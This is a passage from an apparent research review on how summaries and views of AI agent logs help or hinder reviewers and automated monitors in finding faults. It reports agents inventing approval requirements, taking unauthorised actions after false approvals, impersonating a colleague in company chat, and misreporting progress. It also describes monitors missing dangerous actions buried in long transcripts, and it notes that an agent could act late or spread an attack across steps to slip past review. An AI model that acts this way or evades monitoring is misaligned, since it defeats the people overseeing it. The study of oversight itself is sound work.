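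A different type of error may explain this. On the development tasks, nearly all the restrictions were invented. Of the 76 in the new test and the follow-up, 59 came after the system had rejected a request, usually for naming the wrong target. If the summary didn't give the right target, the successor still had to ask for it even with the false requirement removed. In the pre-specified test, replacing the false sentence with the true permission, including the target, reduced the number of runs with a confirmation request from 126 to 43, so the missing target apparently mattered more than the false requirement.

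Adding the true permissions to the end of the same summaries, without removing anything, raised the number of runs that completed the task from 32 to 102 out of 148. It also raised the number of runs that broke a rule from 8 to 16.

False approvals had more serious consequences. In 120 runs that started from summaries containing them, successors took unauthorised actions in 24 with the original text and 7 with the filler. With the full history, they took none. Chu combined two sets of runs for this comparison after seeing the results, and all of the drop came from one model on four task templates. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48.

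Many of the false restrictions began before the agent wrote its summary. In 46 of the 64 from the development tasks, the agent had already connected approval with the action in its reasoning, often as a guess such as "Before publishing, I might need approval". The summary then stated the guess as a requirement. However, the Qwen models could no longer see their earlier reasoning when they wrote the summary, so they can't have copied it.

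The agents' instructions contained the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one that required approval only for actions named in the rules or the user's request. The share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on the development tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new ones. Chu had specified both tests in advance. Agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often, in 2,199 of 3,840 runs compared with 2,205 before the change. The new sentence is suitable only where someone has written down every approval the work requires. Elsewhere it might stop an agent from asking when it should.

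Changing the summary prompt seems to have been less effective. One version had a separate heading for approvals and told the model to include only facts it had seen, but Qwen3-8B still wrote an unsupported restriction in 14 of 237 summaries (5.9%), compared with about 7.4% under the usual prompt.

### Plans that read like facts

An agent also needs a handoff summary to include the next steps. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 requests for such summaries from widely used agent systems and found that 21 required the decisions made or the work remaining. The resulting summary therefore mixes events with the summarising model's own ideas about the task, and the agent can't tell them apart afterwards.

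Min and Chen analysed the summaries that OpenClaw, one of these systems, produced while GPT-5.6 Luna worked on 90 tasks in simulated phone and web apps. They ran each task three times. A judging model labelled a summary entry as supported if its content came from a tool's output or from the previous summary.

| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
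| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Work still to do | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending requests from the user | 1,384 | 86.1% |

These figures are not error rates, because the user's instructions don't count as a source here and accurate restatements of them count as unsupported. The judging model also tended to label too many entries as unsupported, but a false statement could count as supported if the previous summary already contained it. The table is more useful for showing where summaries depart from the recorded results, which happens much more in the plans than in the names and numbers.

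Details tend to disappear over repeated summaries, but every summary, whether the first or a later one, contained about four unsupported decisions and plans. Only about a fifth of these reappeared in the next summary, so most of those in later summaries were new.

To see whether unsupported summary entries caused failures, Min and Chen examined the 44 runs that failed. They excluded nine because the task was faulty, and traced each of the other 35 back from the failed check to the action responsible. In 29 of the 35, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in its summary. Tool outputs supported four of these entries and contradicted three, and the remaining 22 had no support in any tool output.

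The most common fault, found in 15 runs, was that the summary distorted the task. In one case the user wanted to reply to a friend with some film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the list of films, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including those the friend hadn't asked for. In five other runs the summary invented a result that the agent was supposed to report. In some of the remaining runs, it presented partial work as complete.

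The 35 failures came from ten task scenarios, so they are not all independent. If each combination of scenario and fault counts once, 15 of 19 cases followed a summary entry. The tracing also doesn't prove that the agent would have succeeded without the entry, since it might have misread the user's request anyway. Min and Chen got better evidence by removing unsupported entries before the agent saw them. Across two sets of tasks and two models, the share of tasks that the agent completed in all three attempts rose by between 2.1% and 8.9%.

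### Agents' notes and reviewers' summaries

The findings about lost constraints, false approvals and unsupported plans all concern summaries that models wrote for agents, and some may not apply to summaries for people. Min and Chen found much of the unsupported material in the next steps, which a summary for a reviewer doesn't have to include. A model instructed to look for misconduct may also be more likely to keep the standing rules that an agent's notes tend to drop, but none of these studies tested this.

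Other requests could cause the same problem in a reviewer's summary. The summaries in Anthropic's monitoring system include the user's intent, which a log may not establish, just as it doesn't establish what an agent should do next. Similarly, if a model is asked why an agent changed its plan and the log contains no reason, the model may supply one.

Reviewers investigating a long run also need the agents' own notes. A handoff summary is an artefact in the log, because one instance of the agent produces it and the next one uses it. The instance that renamed something without permission had only the summary to go on, and the summary left out the withdrawal, at step 3, of the approval Ben Mehta had given at step 1. A reviewer who saw those two steps but not the summary might conclude that the agent had ignored the withdrawal. A grouping method that put both instances in one group would hide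 the summary that passed between them, and so hide the explanation. Reviewers would also lose the explanation if software removed unsupported entries from a summary and the log kept only the corrected version, because they could no longer see what the summarising model had originally written.

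## What reviewers catch with logs, summaries and linked views

An omission in a summary does most harm when it changes the reviewer's verdict. Testing for this requires showing reviewers different views of the same runs, with faults at known locations. Mohammadi (2026) did this in *trajectory-judge*, using language models as the reviewers, or judges.

### Recall and paired discrimination

The agent in Mohammadi's test handles refund requests at a simulated customer-support desk. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and check that the order is eligible. It then refunds the authorised amount or escalates the case, and writes a reply. A fixed script that follows these rules produced the clean runs. Software made each faulty run by changing one thing in a clean run and replaying it, so each has a single known fault and a clean original. The main test set had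 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault.

Four types leave the final reply unchanged. In these, the agent looks up the order again instead of reading the policy, requests the policy for an invented product code, issues a refund without checking eligibility, or refunds an unauthorised amount. The other two types change the reply, with the agent either stopping early and sending a holding message or adding a promise that nothing in the run supports.

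The first judge, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four fault types leave the reply unchanged, so for these the judge's input was identical to that of the clean run and contained no evidence of the fault. Its recall, the share of faulty runs it flagged, was between 34% and 76% for these types, but this doesn't show an ability to detect them, because it flagged the clean originals just as often.

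Mohammadi's measure, paired discrimination, exposes this by subtracting the flags on the clean originals:

Δ = (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *f*(*c*ᵢ)],

where *x*ᵢ is a faulty run, *c*ᵢ is the clean run it came from, and *f* is 1 if the judge flags the run and 0 if it doesn't. A judge that flags every faulty run and no clean one scores 1. A judge that flags 76% of the faulty runs and 76% of their originals scores 0, as does one that flags everything. The smallest model in the test, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, came close to flagging everything. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which gave it a recall of 99% and a Δ of about −0.01.

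The table compares the reply-only judge with a second judge, which uses the same Qwen model but has access to every step and is told to check each one.

| Type of run | Reply only: flagged | Reply only: Δ | Every step: flagged | Every step: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fault types that leave the reply unchanged | 34% to 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Agent stops early | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
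| Agent adds an invented promise | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |
| Clean runs | 33% | | 0% | |

The range from 34% to 76% reflects the kind of request rather than how easy each hidden fault is to detect. The reply-only judge flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 clean runs that escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer order. Faults that can occur only where a refund is due therefore appeared easiest to catch. In October, Mohammadi repeated the test with the same prompt and a newer version of the software that runs the model. Recall on the four types fell to between 20% and 26%, and Δ was zero again.

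Separating serious faults from minor ones doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the serious faults, those that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation, and 45% of the minor ones. After pairing, the scores were +0.39 for serious faults and +0.05 for minor ones, and both came entirely from the two fault types that change the reply.

The zero does not depend on the model, because any judge that bases its verdict only on the request and the reply will, on average, treat two runs alike if their requests and replies match. The same is true of a person reading a summary. In the nine-step log of the new training method, "cleaned the data" could describe a script that dropped 412 rows or one that dropped none. A reviewer who saw only that phrase might suspect both runs or neither, but couldn't tell them apart.

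### What a judge reads and what it has to check

The step-checking judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. In the five fault types where the fault is a step the agent carried out, it named the correct step for every fault it detected. But 100 clean runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real cases were faulty, nearly half of the judge's flags would be false.

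The two judges had different instructions and read different material, so Mohammadi tested all four combinations of instructions and material in October. The predictions were public before the runs started. For the faults that leave the reply unchanged, Δ was as follows.

| | Instruction: judge the reply | Instruction: check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the request and reply | 0 | about 0 |
| Reads every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

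Telling the judge to check steps that it couldn't read made no difference. When it could read the steps, the instruction mattered for only some faults. A judge that read every step but was asked to assess only the reply still flagged all 100 refunds that skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount. It flagged only 32 of the 50 requests with an invented product code, and 6 of the 50 runs where the agent looked up the order again instead of the policy. A reviewer with full access to a log may therefore miss a fault because they were asked to assess something else.

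The step-checking judge had the opposite weakness, since it rarely compared the reply with the steps. In one run, the agent told the customer it had also cancelled a linked subscription, but the record showed no such cancellation. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In 11 of its 41 misses on invented promises, it mentioned the false sentence and accepted it. It caught all 8 promises worded as an apology with a voucher, but only 1 of the 42 that used the other three wordings. A majority vote of three separate readings tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because the readings mostly missed the same runs.

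These faults were artificial, and the advantage of reading the steps was less clear when a model made its own mistakes. Mohammadi used the larger Qwen model as the agent in 60 cases. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these 13, but also 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. The reply-only judge's flag rate was therefore about 46 percentage points higher for faulty runs than for passed ones, compared with 38 points for the step-checking judge. This small sample gives no sign that the step-checking judge was better.

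This is consistent with the main result, because stopping early changes the reply, and the reply-only judge was already fairly good at detecting that. The checker also can't recognise two of the six fault types, so some of the flags on the 47 runs may have been correct. The 60 cases show that the benefit of a fuller view depends on how often an agent's faults leave its final message unchanged. One simulated support desk and two small models are too narrow a sample to establish how often that happens.

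### Contradicting evidence in failed runs

A fuller view is useful only if the log contains evidence of the fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the failure showed. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those runs, or about 60 of the 95.

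The errors began a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. A reviewer who reads only the last part of a log would often see the failure but not its cause.

One example comes from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply.

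Each of those reports accurately described what the agent was doing, and a summary built from them would probably have said that Alex Turner had not answered. Two observations in the log showed the mistake. We can't expect an agent's account to include evidence the agent overlooked, so reviewers need a way to reach the tool outputs without relying on that account.

The logs also contained failures that didn't come from an agent's reasoning. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the text of 58 Magentic-One runs. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled these runs mostly blamed a different agent. Their labels may still be correct, since they identify the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, but anyone relying on them would not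 learn that the run had crashed. A summary of the agents' messages could easily omit the crash too.

The study behind the 72% has no successful runs for comparison, a weakness that paired discrimination was designed to expose. In a successful run, an agent may also encounter evidence against one of its assumptions, and either correct the assumption or turn out to be right. If that happens in most successful runs, contradicting evidence would be a poor warning sign. The study's annotator also knew that every run had failed and was looking for the error responsible, whereas a reviewer often doesn't know whether anything went wrong.

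A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and annotated it. Claude rated its confidence as high for 38 of the 95 records, medium for 55 and low for two. Wang, Wen and colleagues compared its results with existing human labels where they could. In 37 of 88 runs, Claude placed the origin of the error before the step that people had marked as decisive. The origin and the decisive step can legitimately differ, because an early error may still be correctable later, so this comparison doesn't show how accurately Claude recognised contradicting evidence.

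### Why the full log can also fail a reviewer

The results so far seem to favour giving reviewers the whole log. But Mohammadi's clean runs had only six steps, and Wang, Wen and colleagues excluded seven logs of more than 200,000 characters. Real agents' logs can be many times longer, and models become less reliable at finding a dangerous action as the text around it grows.

In 2026, researchers tested whether Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro miss dangerous actions more often in long transcripts. They took transcripts in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall and added 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work to the start of each. The models missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. Their instructions resembled those Anthropic uses for automated monitoring, and the researchers adjusted them for each model to keep false alarms on clean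 transcripts below 2%.

A ratio like this depends heavily on the starting point. A model whose miss rate rises from 1% to 30% has the same 30-fold increase as one whose rate rises from 0.1% to 3%, but only the first would be useless for some purposes. The researchers also didn't measure false alarms precisely, so the results are better for comparing one model at different lengths than for ranking the three models.

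The action's position mattered as well as the log's length, and models did worst when the action was in the middle. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the transcript and 100,000 after it, a model without extended reasoning caught only 5% of cases. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better.

The models missed even some obvious attacks when the transcript was long. In another version of the test, the researchers inserted an attack of this kind into an ordinary coding session, such as a command that sent the user's data to an outside address. Models could identify these attacks if the transcript stopped immediately afterwards. Running the monitor at several points during the session therefore helped. Reminders after each tool call to look for malicious actions also helped, but not in the less obvious firewall cases when there was harmless text on both sides.

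Models released since then may lose less accuracy on long transcripts, so the figures may not apply to current monitors. They still weaken the assumption that a reviewer with the complete log has the best chance of finding a fault. A harmful agent could also exploit this loss of accuracy by waiting until late in a session to act.

Hierarchical summarisation avoids very long inputs, but the first summary may leave out the dangerous action. Checking a log in sections, with the original text of each section available, shortens each input without discarding anything. However, all the attacks in these tests took place within a short stretch of the log. If an attack were spread across several harmless-looking steps far apart, a reviewer working section by section might never see them together.

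### How summaries and traces affect people

People may react to a summary differently than models do. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study, one with its design and analysis fixed in advance. Each of the 559 participants solved ten reasoning problems, similar to those in the US law school admission test, with help from a language model. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw its full reasoning trace before the answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning alongside the answer.

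Participants who saw summaries trusted the model more and found it more pleasant to use than those who saw only answers, but they solved the problems no better. With an open-weight model that produced long traces, participants who saw the full traces did worse than those who saw only answers.

All three groups substantially overestimated how well they had done. Fernandes and colleagues found that this overestimation was associated more with how pleasant the interaction was than with how much participants trusted the model. They interpret this as a fluency effect, in which people mistake text that is easy to read for a sign that they have understood the problem. This could be a particular problem with reasoning summaries, which may drop the original's hedges and false starts, making them easier to read.

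The study is only indirect evidence about reviewing agents. Participants solved short problems, whereas a reviewer has to find a fault in work an agent has already done. A summary that doesn't help someone answer a logic question might still help them find the right page of a log. Some of the difference between the groups could also be due to timing instead of length, because the full trace appeared before the answer and the summary appeared beside it.

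Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people would judge their performance better if the interface first asked for their own reasoning. Similarly, a reviewer might, before reading the agent's explanation, write down what evidence a claim would need, though the study didn't test this.

### Atlas and its linked views

A linked view keeps the summary and the log together, so the reader can start from an overview and open the evidence behind any part of it. LEDGER links claims to evidence in this way. Some of the researchers Suh and colleagues interviewed had already made their own linked views. One asked the agent for a session history with clickable decision points. Another had built a graph for checking each task against its original specification, and a third used a graph to track which hypotheses supported or contradicted one another.

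Suh and colleagues' own system, Atlas, organises a run at three levels:

- The goal is what the researcher wanted to find out.
- The decisions form a branching tree, which shows the directions that the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with its reasons.
- The artefacts are the papers, hypotheses, experiments and reports that the agent collected or produced.

Links between the levels let a reader trace a finding back to the decision that produced it, and from there to the goal. A reader can also display the same artefacts in six ways, depending on the question. A table is useful for comparing papers, a timeline for seeing when they appeared, and a graph for seeing which experiments they relate to.

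The tree can show options that the agent rejected. In Suh and colleagues' hypothetical run, the agent narrowed six families of models to two. A ZOOM view would show only the two that the later experiments used, because a dropped option produces nothing for a later step to read. In Atlas, the other four could appear as a branch that the agent ruled out. In the nine-step log, the tree might also show the decision to test more seeds and the choice of seed 4 over the others.

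The 412 dropped rows are harder to catch. Discarding them was a side effect of the agent's cleaning script rather than a decision, so a tree of decisions might leave it out. The full transcript would still include the notice about them, but a reader would have to find it.

To test Atlas, Suh and colleagues asked 14 researchers to review two long research runs, one in Atlas and one in a standard workspace with a chat and a list of artefacts. They varied which workspace went with which run. Both workspaces contained the complete transcript and all the artefacts, so any advantage for Atlas had to come from how it arranged them. Participants reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer, the artefacts easier to understand and the connection to the research goal easier to see. They also reported a substantially lower workload with Atlas.

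These are the participants' own ratings, and they don't establish that anyone found more errors. Participants presumably knew which workspace was new and may have rated it generously. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to an interface even though it didn't improve their performance. A lower workload could mean that Atlas saved participants the effort of searching the transcript, or that they checked less of it.

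## Measuring whether a summary keeps what a reviewer needs

To find out whether a summary contains the evidence that would change a reviewer's verdict, someone has to list the artefacts the reviewer needs and count how many the summary includes.

### Measures and where they come from

Let *N* be the set of artefacts that a reviewer needs for a particular purpose, and *V* the set that a summary shows or links to individually. Then

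artefact recall = |*V* ∩ *N*| ÷ |*N*|, and

artefact precision = |*V* ∩ *N*| ÷ |*V*|.

A general link to the log doesn't count towards *V*, because any summary with such a link would then have perfect recall.

The precision formula is Alper and colleagues' port score, where *N* stands for the ports that the workflow's author had left visible. Artefact recall adapts the measure that researchers use to evaluate search engines, and work on provenance and logs has similar measures. The residual utility that Missier and colleagues proposed for ProvAbs equals artefact recall if each needed artefact has a utility of 1, everything else has 0, and the user hasn't chosen to hide any needed artefact. *LogDx-CI* (Oin, 2026) compares ways of shortening the logs of failed software builds. Part of the score is "required-signal recall", the share of a fixed list of clues that a model's diagnosis includes.

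Another published measure uses the entire log in place of *N*. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, define omission as

*Om* = 1 − |{*a* ∈ *L* : some claim in *R* matches *a*}| ÷ |*L*|,

where *L* is the actions in the log and *R* is the agent's final report. In a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions, the reports referred to about one action in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading files or running commands. These lists recovered about a fifth of the log.

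Both results sound worse than they are, because most actions don't need reporting and the formula matches each claim to at most one action, so "ran the tests after every edit" counts as a single mention. Neither result depended on whether the session later needed human correction. Counting all actions equally therefore seems a poor way to judge whether a report is adequate, which is a reason to count only the artefacts in *N*.

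Three further measures cover the steps, the claims and the effort of reaching the evidence.

| Measure | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact precision | share of the artefacts shown that the reviewer needs | published in 2016 as port precision |
| Artefact recall | share of the needed artefacts that the summary shows | adapted from search-engine evaluation |
| Omission | share of all logged actions that no claim mentions | published in 2026 |
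| Step coverage | share of the run's main phases that the summary includes | adapted from the 2016 step score |
| Claim support | share of claims from which links lead to at least one supporting artefact | adapted from LEDGER's support paths |
| Link distance | fewest links from the summary to a needed artefact, averaged over *N* | adapted from distance in a graph |

False links can improve the last two scores, so both are only as reliable as the graph behind them.

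### Scoring the nine-step log

In the invented log of the new training method, a reviewer who wants to check the claim of success needs the notice about dropped rows (D2), the failed first test (D3), the full set of scores (D4) and the report itself (D7). The winning score (D5) isn't in *N* because D4 contains it.

| View | *V* | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups | D1, D5, D7 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
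| ZOOM, with the two decisions marked | D1, D7 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Three groups, with D2, D3 and D4 bookmarked | D1, D2, D3, D4, D5, D7 | 4/4 | 4/6 |
| Full log | D1 to D7 | 4/4 | 4/7 |

The three-group view has perfect step coverage, because it includes all three phases, and perfect claim support, because the report's one claim links to the score of 73.1%. Only recall shows that most of the evidence against the claim is missing. The ZOOM view would rank higher on precision alone, but only because it hides D5.

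Suppose a reader needs one click to open a visible artefact and two to open one inside a group. The link distance for the three-group view is then (1 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 4 = 1.75, and the bookmarks reduce it to 1. The measure assumes that the reader looks for the evidence at all.

The perfect recall with bookmarks doesn't show that bookmarks work, because the bookmarks and *N* are the same list apart from the report. The full log's precision looks fairly good only because the log is short. With 500 artefacts and the same four needed, precision would be under 1%.

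The scores also change with the reviewer's purpose. A reviewer who wanted to rerun the test would add the clean file (D1) to *N*, which would raise the three-group view's recall to 2/5 and its precision to 2/3. A colleague who wanted only to reuse the data might need D1 and D2, for a recall of 1/2. A recall score is therefore hard to interpret unless it is published with *N* and the reviewer's purpose. The 98% completeness rate for Anthropic's summaries has this problem, because Sumers and colleagues don't list which aspects of an interaction counted as important.

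### Who decides what the reviewer needs

One way to measure this is to list, before the run, what the summary should keep. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, using a test in which agents rebuild an existing program. The task prompt contains three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Salle and colleagues checked which of these rules each handoff summary kept.

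The result of a run can't influence a list written in advance, and the same list works for many runs. However, the list includes only what its author foresaw. A checklist for machine-learning experiments could reasonably require all excluded data and the score from every seed, which would cover D2 and D4, but it would have no entry for an unusual fault. An agent that knows the checklist may also learn to report those items and little else.

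Reviewers who read the full log before choosing what a summary should keep can include events they did not expect. For 100 real coding sessions, Sun and colleagues had annotators mark the smallest set of evidence that would reveal the decision the user later objected to. Reviewers reached final agreement on 93 sessions. But users object only to what they notice, so this method leaves out mistakes that nobody caught. Reviewers who know how a run ended may also give too much weight to whatever seems to explain the outcome. The method is hardly practical for the longest logs.

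*N* can also come from summaries that experts wrote in the past. The system in *OmitEHR* (2026) learned which facts in a patient's record matter from clinicians' older summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians then reviewed 25 new admissions and confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions found by the system per model-written summary, compared with 3.3 found by a method that used a language model throughout. An omission counted if either clinician confirmed it, so requiring both would probably give lower figures. This approach treats whatever clinicians habitually left out as unimportant. It also needs a large archive of expert summaries, which most teams that run AI agents are unlikely to have.

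Planting faults gives the most exact list of the evidence a reviewer needs, because the experimenter knows where that evidence is. Sun and colleagues took a set of software projects and changed five documented behaviours in each. Every change passed the existing tests but failed a new test written for it. To catch such a change, a reviewer needs the altered code and the passage of documentation it contradicts.

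Planted faults may not resemble real ones. Mohammadi notes that each fault in the refund test breaks one rule at one step, while in real runs one failure leads to others. Planting a fault can also leave clues. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunded the full order total but the reply gave the authorised amount. When a language model handled the cases, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had refunded. A judge reading the steps of the planted runs could therefore notice a mismatch that was absent from the model's own replies.

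The choice of method can change which system looks best. Using Sun and colleagues' evidence graph, GLM-5.3 scored 0.71 for locating planted changes and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.43. For finding the evidence behind real users' objections, Sonnet 5 scored 0.60 and GLM-5.3 scored 0.57. The material also differed, since the planted changes were in code and the objections concerned agents' logs. Even so, a ranking based on one kind of *N* may not hold for another.

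### What current benchmarks report

Some benchmarks measure whether a summary keeps particular items. In the program-rebuilding test, the first handoff summary in a run was missing an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Recall therefore fell from 0.69 to 0.36 to 0.12, even though the models were explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules, those by GPT-5.4 1.76 and those by GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The later averages come only from runs with many compactions, so part of the decline may reflect which models those runs used.

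Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A judge from a different model family put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, so these figures depend somewhat on the grader. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested similar instructions, such as "don't act until I tell you to", and found that summaries retained at most 28.6% of them in one of its settings.

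Other benchmarks measure whether an agent can finish its task from the summary. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. Partway through a successful run, a model compressed the history to about a tenth of its length. An agent then had to finish the task from the compressed version, using no more actions than the original run had left. The average success rate across 12 summarising models was 56.7%, and the best, Claude Opus 5, reached 68.5%. The limit on actions is strict, so some agents may have failed because they took a longer route, not because the summary left out information.

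The effect depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In web-search tasks, average success was 53% when compaction came a quarter of the way through and 35% when it came three-quarters of the way through. In coding tasks, it rose from 64% to 86%, probably in part because the agent had already saved much of its work in files. At the quarter mark, coding agents did about as well without a summary (67%) as with one (64%). A reviewer often has the files too, and in that case the summary most needs to include artefacts that exist only in the log, such as the notice about the 412 dropped rows.

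A benchmark that records only whether the program works can miss instructions lost from a summary. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when compaction happened more often, even though their summaries were dropping rules.

*SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) is the benchmark closest to a reviewer's task, though its logs record computer failures rather than agents' actions. It has 90 logs, generated from real incident reports and averaging 56,000 entries each. A model has to search each log and write a summary with a timeline, a diagnosis and the evidence for both. Two judge models then compare each summary with a reference summary. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 0.73 out of 1, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.61.

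The best models scored close to full marks for the diagnosis but typically only 0.7 to 0.8 for the timeline and for supporting their claims with evidence. Where GPT-5.4's support was weakest, this was mainly because it had omitted or misread the critical evidence. This is a milder version of the 2016 result, in which summaries kept the steps but lost the data. However, the judges saw the reference but not the log, and one of them sometimes penalised harmless extra details, so a summary could lose marks for including good evidence that wasn't in the reference. Both companies have since released stronger models.

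Omissions are hard to detect automatically because they leave no text to check. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) proposes replacing a fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measuring how much this changes the probability that a model would write the summary. The change should be larger if the summary contains the fact. In 80 matched pairs of summaries, the method separated those that included a fact from those that omitted it with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Someone still has to choose which fact to test, so the method can help establish *V* but not *N*.

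### What each remedy guarantees

| Remedy | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmarks | a marked artefact stays visible | whether anyone marked the right ones |
| Rules that keep errors and failed tests | everything that fits the rule stays visible | evidence that doesn't look like an error |
| Links to source records | a reader can open the original | whether the reader has a reason to |
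| Notices of what was left out | a reader knows that something is missing | whether it matters |
| A separate view for each purpose | the selection follows a stated purpose | needs that no view was designed for |

Rules that always keep errors don't require anyone to know the run in advance. *HarnessBridge* (2026) uses a strict version, giving a shortened tool output full marks only if it keeps every error message, file path, line number and numeric value word for word. In the invented log, a rule for errors and failed tests would add D3 at most, giving a recall of 2/4. It would miss D2, which is a notice, and D4, which is a table of scores. A rule that kept every number would catch both, but it would also keep much of the log, because machine-learning logs consist largely of numbers.

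*LogDx-CI* gives these rules a more realistic test, using build logs. A filter that kept lines with typical failure words, plus a few lines around them, led to an average diagnosis score of 0.64 out of 1. Giving the model the whole log scored 0.35, partly because models often gave no diagnosis when the input was too long. The better of two model-written summaries scored 0.66. The filter failed when words such as "error" appeared in routine progress messages, and one log of 10,000 lines still came to 359,000 tokens after filtering. Oin got the top score, 0.67, by switching to other shortening methods, such as keeping only the last 200 lines, whenever the filtered text was too long. With only 35 logs, these averages could shift by about 0.05, so the top methods are effectively tied. Every build had also failed, so there was always a failure to find, whereas an agent that wrongly reports success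 may leave no error message.

Links to the original can make up for a poor summary if the reader knows there is a problem. When Oin let a model search the full log as well, the gap between the best and worst of the 11 shortening methods fell from 0.42 to 0.06. The shortest version, at about 810 tokens per log, rose from 0.25 to 0.69.

Salle and colleagues, by contrast, found no reliable benefit for any model when they saved an agent's full history to a file and gave its location in the handoff summary. GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. These tasks leave most of an agent's progress in files anyway, so there may have been little to recover. Unlike Oin's model, these agents also had no failure to explain, and an agent that doesn't know a rule is missing has no reason to search for it.

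A label saying what was hidden could supply that reason. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), language models were poor at detecting that information had been removed from a text, and did worse when less was missing. Placeholders at the gaps improved their performance substantially. In the invented log, the first group could carry the label "1 script and 1 notice hidden". Software can produce this label by subtracting the visible artefacts from the recorded ones, so it doesn't rely on the summarising model to report what it dropped. The label has to give the type of each hidden item, because a count such as "494 artefacts hidden" would be true of almost any long run and wouldn't help a reviewer.

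Kim and colleagues suggest a related notice for LEDGER that would highlight unsupported claims and artefacts that no later step checked. In the invented log, it would highlight the clean file because no later step checks it, and a reviewer who asked how the agent had produced that file would probably find the dropped rows.

Separate views let a person writing a publication and a person looking for a fault each see a different selection. They take more work to design, since each needs its own *N*. They help least in an investigation of misconduct, where the reviewer may not know in advance what to look for.

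### An experiment with human reviewers

None of these benchmarks tests whether people reach better verdicts when artefact recall is higher. *Information Needs in Code Review* proposes a study that would come closer to testing this. Reviewers of real code changes written by agents would see the change alone, the raw log, or evidence extracted from the log. Language models would then review the same material, to find out which kind of evidence brings their decisions closest to those of the human reviewers. Real changes make the study realistic, but nobody can be sure which of them contain faults.

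A controlled experiment could start from clean runs and plant one fault in a copy of each. Several summarising models would prepare the same views of every run, because a result from one model might not hold for others. The views could be the final report, a grouped graph, a written summary, the same summary with bookmarks and notices, and the full log. Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to views and give everyone the same instructions and time limit. No reviewer would see both the clean and faulty versions of a run, since comparing them would reveal the fault.

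The main outcome would be paired discrimination, as in the refund test. Reviewers would also have to name the artefact that revealed the fault, so that a lucky guess didn't count as a detection. Because the planted fault determines *N*, the researchers could calculate each view's artefact recall and test whether recall predicts discrimination. If it didn't, the measure would be of little use, however carefully *N* was chosen. A smaller set of real faults, established by thorough investigation, would show whether the results extend beyond planted ones.

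Reviewers' confidence would be a poor substitute for these outcomes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. Their confidence was about the same in every task, but the share of defects they found varied substantially. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

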